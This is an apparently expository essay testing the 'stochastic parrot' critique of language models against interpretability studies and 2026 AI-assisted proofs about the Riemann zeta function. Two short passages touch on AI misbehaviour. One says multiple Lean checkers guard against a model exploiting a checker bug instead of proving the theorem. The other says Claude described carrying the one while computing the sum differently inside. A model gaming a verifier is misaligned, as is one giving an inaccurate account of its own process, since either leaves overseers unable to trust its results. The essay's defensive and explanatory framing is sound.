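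Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a more negative result with models of up to 32 billion parameters that wrote programs for grid puzzles. A handful of fine-tuning examples taught the models to combine steps, if the examples had no simpler solution. Reinforcement learning preserved this skill but did not extend it to longer combinations. Using a larger model, at least up to 32 billion parameters, evidently doesn't guarantee the extension that Yuan and colleagues observed in an 8-billion-parameter model.

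Training at the leading companies uses far more computing power and a wider range of tasks, and in many of them the model runs programs, reads the results and tries again. A program's output can give the model information it could not have produced by itself, so a comparison with a base model working without such help is unfair, however many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found. Outsiders can seldom check, because a pass@k comparison needs both the base model and the trained one, and companies rarely publish the base models behind their best products.

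The numbers, such as a crossing at 128 or 256 attempts, are unlikely to carry over, since they depend on the benchmark and on how much the base model already solves. The need for occasional successes should carry over, because it follows from how GRPO calculates advantages, which doesn't depend on the model's size. But a stronger base model can produce complete solutions to more problems and has more component skills to combine, and each round of training can make harder problems solvable in the next. A long run could therefore produce a model that solves problems far beyond those the base model would solve in a feasible number of attempts, even if each update only raised the probability of something the model had just written.

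## Whether models only reproduce frequent patterns

Every language model starts by learning to predict text, and some critics hold that it never gets beyond the patterns in that text. The best-known version of this criticism is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part in its output.

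Their reason was that the training text contains only words, not the things they refer to. Bender and Koller had illustrated this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with an octopus that listens in on the messages two people on separate islands send each other by cable. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and can eventually pass for one of the islanders in small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a stick. On this view, the reader supplies any meaning in a model's output. Bender and Hanna still defend the view in *The AI Con* (2025), which calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

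People use the parrot label for at least three claims, and each predicts something different:

- Models copy passages. If so, long stretches of their output should turn up word for word in the training text.
- Models recombine common patterns and choose among them by frequency. Their output can then be new, but counts should predict it, and a model should fail when the right answer is an uncommon pattern.
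- Models do no computation beyond such statistics. In that case, a model should only guess where counts give no information, and nothing inside it should work like a calculation or keep track of the situation that a text describes.

The claim about copying is wrong as a general description, since almost all long runs of tokens that models write are new. The claim about recombination is partly right. Simple counts match many of a small model's predictions, and GPT-4 did much worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. The claim about computation is the hardest to test from a model's output alone, because a large enough table of statistics can give the same answers as a calculation. Researchers therefore look inside networks and change what they find there to see whether the output changes as expected.

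A model could do a great deal of computation without grasping meaning, just as a pocket calculator adds numbers without understanding what they stand for. Such a model would still fit the part of Bender and colleagues' description that concerns meaning.

### How predicting text can reward computation

Suppose the training text includes addition problems with two numbers between 0 and 999, and each total is one token. If the text contains 10,000 of the million possible problems, a table of counts contains the totals for only that 1%. For the other 99%, its predictions can only be based on how common each total is, which gives a loss of about 7.4 nats per problem. A procedure that adds the two numbers has zero loss on every problem.

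Memorising the 10,000 sums would also reduce the loss on those sums to zero. But in pretraining a model sees most texts only once or a few times, so a sum is usually new when the model has to predict the total. Even a rough procedure for addition helps more with a new sum than memorised sums, which don't help at all. The procedure may also need fewer parameters than a long table of memorised sums.

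Next-token prediction can reward computation, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any. The gain can be tiny. If one token in a million is the total of a sum, a perfect addition procedure lowers the average loss by only about 0.000007 nats. Training may also never find a procedure that has no partly working version, as in the parity task.

### A learned algorithm for addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out one such procedure in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Every training pair appeared equally often and the test pairs never appeared, so the network could not use how often it had seen a pair to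 answer the test.

At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After thousands more passes through the training data, it got almost every test pair right, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. By then it was using trigonometry to add the numbers. For a whole number $k$, each number $n$ can be placed on a dial at an angle of $360\times kn/113$ degrees, ignoring full turns. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network used five of these dials, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

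Take 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17:

1. On the dial with $k=14$, 70 sits at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It multiplies these to get $\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$, which equals $\cos(x+y)$, and does the same for the sine. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after a full turn.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°. The number 17 sits at 38.2°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
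4. It adds up the scores from all five dials.

A single dial isn't enough, because wrong answers can sit very close to the right one. If all dials count equally, three of the candidates score:

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

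On two of the dials 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17, and the other three rule it out.

To check that the network worked this way, the researchers removed one frequency at a time. Removing any of the five made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five improved the predictions, because what remained of the memorised answers had been interfering with them.

This proves that a transformer can learn a real algorithm from examples, but not that language models do, because the network was tiny and was trained on one task, with thousands of passes over the same data and a penalty on large parameters that favoured compact solutions. Even on this task, training can lead to different procedures, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues report in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

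The evidence on arithmetic in actual language models is mixed. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters also represent numbers partly as angles and use those angles to add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as becoming active when the result lies in a certain range. Switching off the neurons behind a rule mainly impaired performance on the sums to which that rule applied.

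*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a memorised table with a procedure, as schoolchildren do. One pathway estimated the total, and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fitted both results. The table of last digits has at most a hundred entries, but it applies to sums of any size, including ones that no text contains.

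When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. So the explanation followed a very common pattern in the training text, while the answer came from a different process inside the network.

### A board inside the network

Addition has short inputs and a fixed rule. Text that describes a changing situation is a harder case. Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied an example in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, and a disc may have changed colour many times since it was placed.

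Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. Its input was a list of squares, each an arbitrary token, with no mention of a board or colours. After training, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. To test whether it had memorised the openings, the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, 0.02% of the new copy's predictions were illegal.

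They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal vectors. It got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe trained on a transformer with random parameters.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the transformer uses information about the board, because the probe might compute the board itself from traces of the move list. So the researchers edited the transformer's vectors until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white, and left the list of moves alone. The transformer's predictions then fit the altered board, as they should if it used this information. Over 1,000 test cases, the predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.68 squares on average before the edit and by 0.12 after. The method worked just as well for boards that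 no legal game can reach, where the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have contained such a position, so the transformer could not have copied these moves from a stored sequence.

The original probe had to be fairly complicated, which left some doubt about whether the network represented the board or the probe computed it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that doubt by showing that a much simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The same network predicts both players' moves, so it is convenient to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

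Critics accept most of this but dispute the name "world model". *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined individual neurons and found many separate rules, each covering a few squares under particular conditions. The network seems to lack a single general rule for flipping discs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a more damaging case in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models nearly always suggested a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their predictions included streets that don't exist, and a few forced detours made many routes fail. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. The model predicted the orbits well, but the forces it gave after fine-tuning didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

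The loss would lead one to expect these failures. It measures predictions, so training does little to make a model's internal picture more accurate than predicting its data requires. Random Othello games reach many kinds of positions, and a model needs an accurate board to handle them, whereas ordinary taxi routes leave much of the map untested. The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's answers in unusual situations. It doesn't support the claim that nothing is computed, because a patchwork of local rules that yields an almost perfect board, and then legal moves from that board, is still a computation. Recovering the board this way also counts somewhat against the octopus argument, at least for a game in which the moves fully determine the board, though ordinary text leaves out much more.

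### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it may seem that it never looks further ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming couplets this way, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

Researchers gave a language model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They then examined the model's features, which are patterns of activity that represent recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

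The researchers again tested this by intervening. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Across a set of poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The earlier words changed too, so that the sentence still made sense.

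Next-token prediction could reward planning, even though it never scores a plan directly. A poet who intends to end on "rabbit" chooses the preceding words with that in mind, so a model that has already predicted the ending can predict those words better than one that hasn't.

This evidence has several limits. The features come from an approximation of the network that misses part of what the network does, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also worked at the company that makes the model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it. The plan covers only one line. The frequencies in the training text may well have supplied the two candidates, since "grab it", "rabbit" and "habit" are familiar rhymes. But a model that only added likely words to the existing text would not have used the inserted "green" several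 words before the end of the line, so recombination of common patterns and computation work together here.

### More zeros on the critical line

People already know how to produce sums, game moves and couplets. Proving an unsolved conjecture is a different kind of test, because the training text can't contain a proof of it.

In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude improved a long-standing result about the Riemann zeta function. This function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where it equals zero describe how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on the critical line, the vertical line where the real part is exactly one half. Before August, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

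According to Anthropic, an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies of the model, each with its own tasks), which wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, and reviewed one another's arguments. The employee mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude chose the mathematics, and it decided to switch from the hypothesis to the share of zeros on the critical line.

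In 1973, Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, later showed how to use those techniques without that assumption. For the proof, Claude combined these results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In the resulting framework, zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off the line contribute negatively, and the proof uses two kinds of total to bound how many there are.

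For example, suppose 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100. Negative numbers only lower the sum, so the positive ones must add up to at least 80. If there are $n$ positive numbers, their squares add up to at least $80^2/n$. That can't be more than 100, so $n$ is at least 64. The inequality is elementary. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was to treat positive and negative contributions together in one large space without insisting on separating them neatly first.

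Subagents checked the result by looking for counterexamples and proving it again from scratch, and they searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two mathematicians at the company then studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude and another employee also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

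James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. He saw no way for this approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove it, because exceptions could still make up a vanishingly small share of the infinitely many zeros.

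The figure itself bears on the claim about frequency, because any model that completed a sentence about the best proven share from its training text would have written 41.6%. The training text may have affected the work in a different way. Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress, and Anthropic suggests that it had picked this up from what people write about open problems and the limits of AI.

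### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the full hypothesis. The proof also covers a generalisation to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published it only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines how the argument runs:

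1. The hard part is an estimate. A certain weighted sum over prime numbers, measured against its expected value, stays below a limit of roughly $\sqrt{x}$ on very long stretches of the number line. The proof gets this from long chains of theta lifts, which carry information from one kind of highly symmetrical function to another, together with other advanced tools of modern number theory.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sum fluctuate more than this limit allows, so there is no such zero.
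3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line. A zero to the left would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none there either.

Alpöge contributed much more than the employee did in August. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale version. From then on, he writes, Claude went well ahead of him. His main example is Claude's suggestion that, for a sum over numbers up to $X$, the chain of theta lifts should be about $\sqrt{X}$ links long, so that the construction grows with the problem. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

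Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who made the right choices at the right moments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also notes that the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. But it is hard to say how much guidance such results generally need. Torres (2026) summarises a report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

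### What the checking contributed

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had checked that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent programs accept every step. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own tests and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

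Several programs are used because any one of them might contain a bug that a model could in principle exploit instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* that he had never seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. His checker comes with a proof that it works correctly.

Checking also helps while a model is searching for a proof. Suppose a model gets each line of a 76,000-line proof right 99.9% of the time. If it wrote the whole proof in one go, the chance of having no errors would be about 1 in $10^{33}$. If a checker rejected each wrong line as soon as it appeared, the model would have to rewrite only about 76 lines. A text predictor that makes occasional errors can therefore be part of a system that reliably produces very long proofs. These results are thus partly due to Lean and to the people who built it and Mathlib.

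But a checker can't find a proof, because it accepts any valid step and nearly all valid steps don't lead to one. If a proof depends on 50 choices with ten plausible options each, and only the finished argument shows whether they were good, then a blind search has $10^{50}$ combinations to try. Someone or something has to propose the right intermediate results often enough for the search to succeed. Claude proposed almost all of them in August, and Alpöge and Claude proposed them together in November.

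Most of the 17 million lines in the first version of the Riemann proof were also unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the short version also passed all checks. The excess length of the first version fits a process that generates a great deal of text and keeps whatever passes.

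### The reply that models recombine known techniques

The proofs largely refute the claim that models only repeat what they have read. Aaronson (2026) used the old label "stochastic parrots" as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to tell indignant readers that he was joking. A more careful objection is that the model rearranged techniques that people had invented. Marcus writes that, as far as he has heard, the proof hasn't introduced any new techniques or concepts. He compares it to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 through brute force and had few other uses.

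Much evidence supports this. Claude's August result draws on named papers, as Anthropic says. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the November proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The mathematician Terence Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof appears to use the full power of recent work in several deep areas. A model trained without this literature would presumably not have found either proof.

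Yet in this reply Marcus gives up the claim about computation. Deep Blue calculated the consequences of chess moves, and nobody thought it was repeating the most common ones. Marcus's real concern is how far success in mathematics carries over to fields where no program can check the answers. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a separate question from whether models only reproduce frequent patterns.

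If "recombine" means choosing combinations because they are common, these results contradict the claim. Claude's search of the literature found no earlier paper that had combined the same ingredients to reach 67.2%, and a chain of theta lifts whose length grows with the problem was hardly standard. Pattern frequency may well explain why each technique was familiar to the model, but it can't explain why this particular arrangement was right.

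If "recombine" means any new arrangement of known parts, the claim is true, but it also covers most human mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s relied on elliptic curves, modular forms and Galois representations, all developed by earlier mathematicians, yet people still regard the proof as his. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, made a similar point about an earlier AI result. He said OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a conjecture in geometry, but he thought no human deserved the credit for the solution. Andrew Sutherland of MIT assigns credit differently. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him calling the Riemann proof a "human triumph" that includes the people who built language models and Lean.

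Mathematicians have also had ideas that are harder to describe as recombination. Évariste Galois, for instance, introduced a way of thinking about equations that changed which questions people asked. It isn't clear yet whether the Riemann proof contains an idea of that kind, because nobody has fully understood it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI models, but it still reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. A version in ordinary language is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

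Common opinion can still dominate what a model writes about mathematics, even when the model can do the mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of the hypothesis being proved within about 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters didn't do much better. A week before the announcement, they still expected a proof around 2035.
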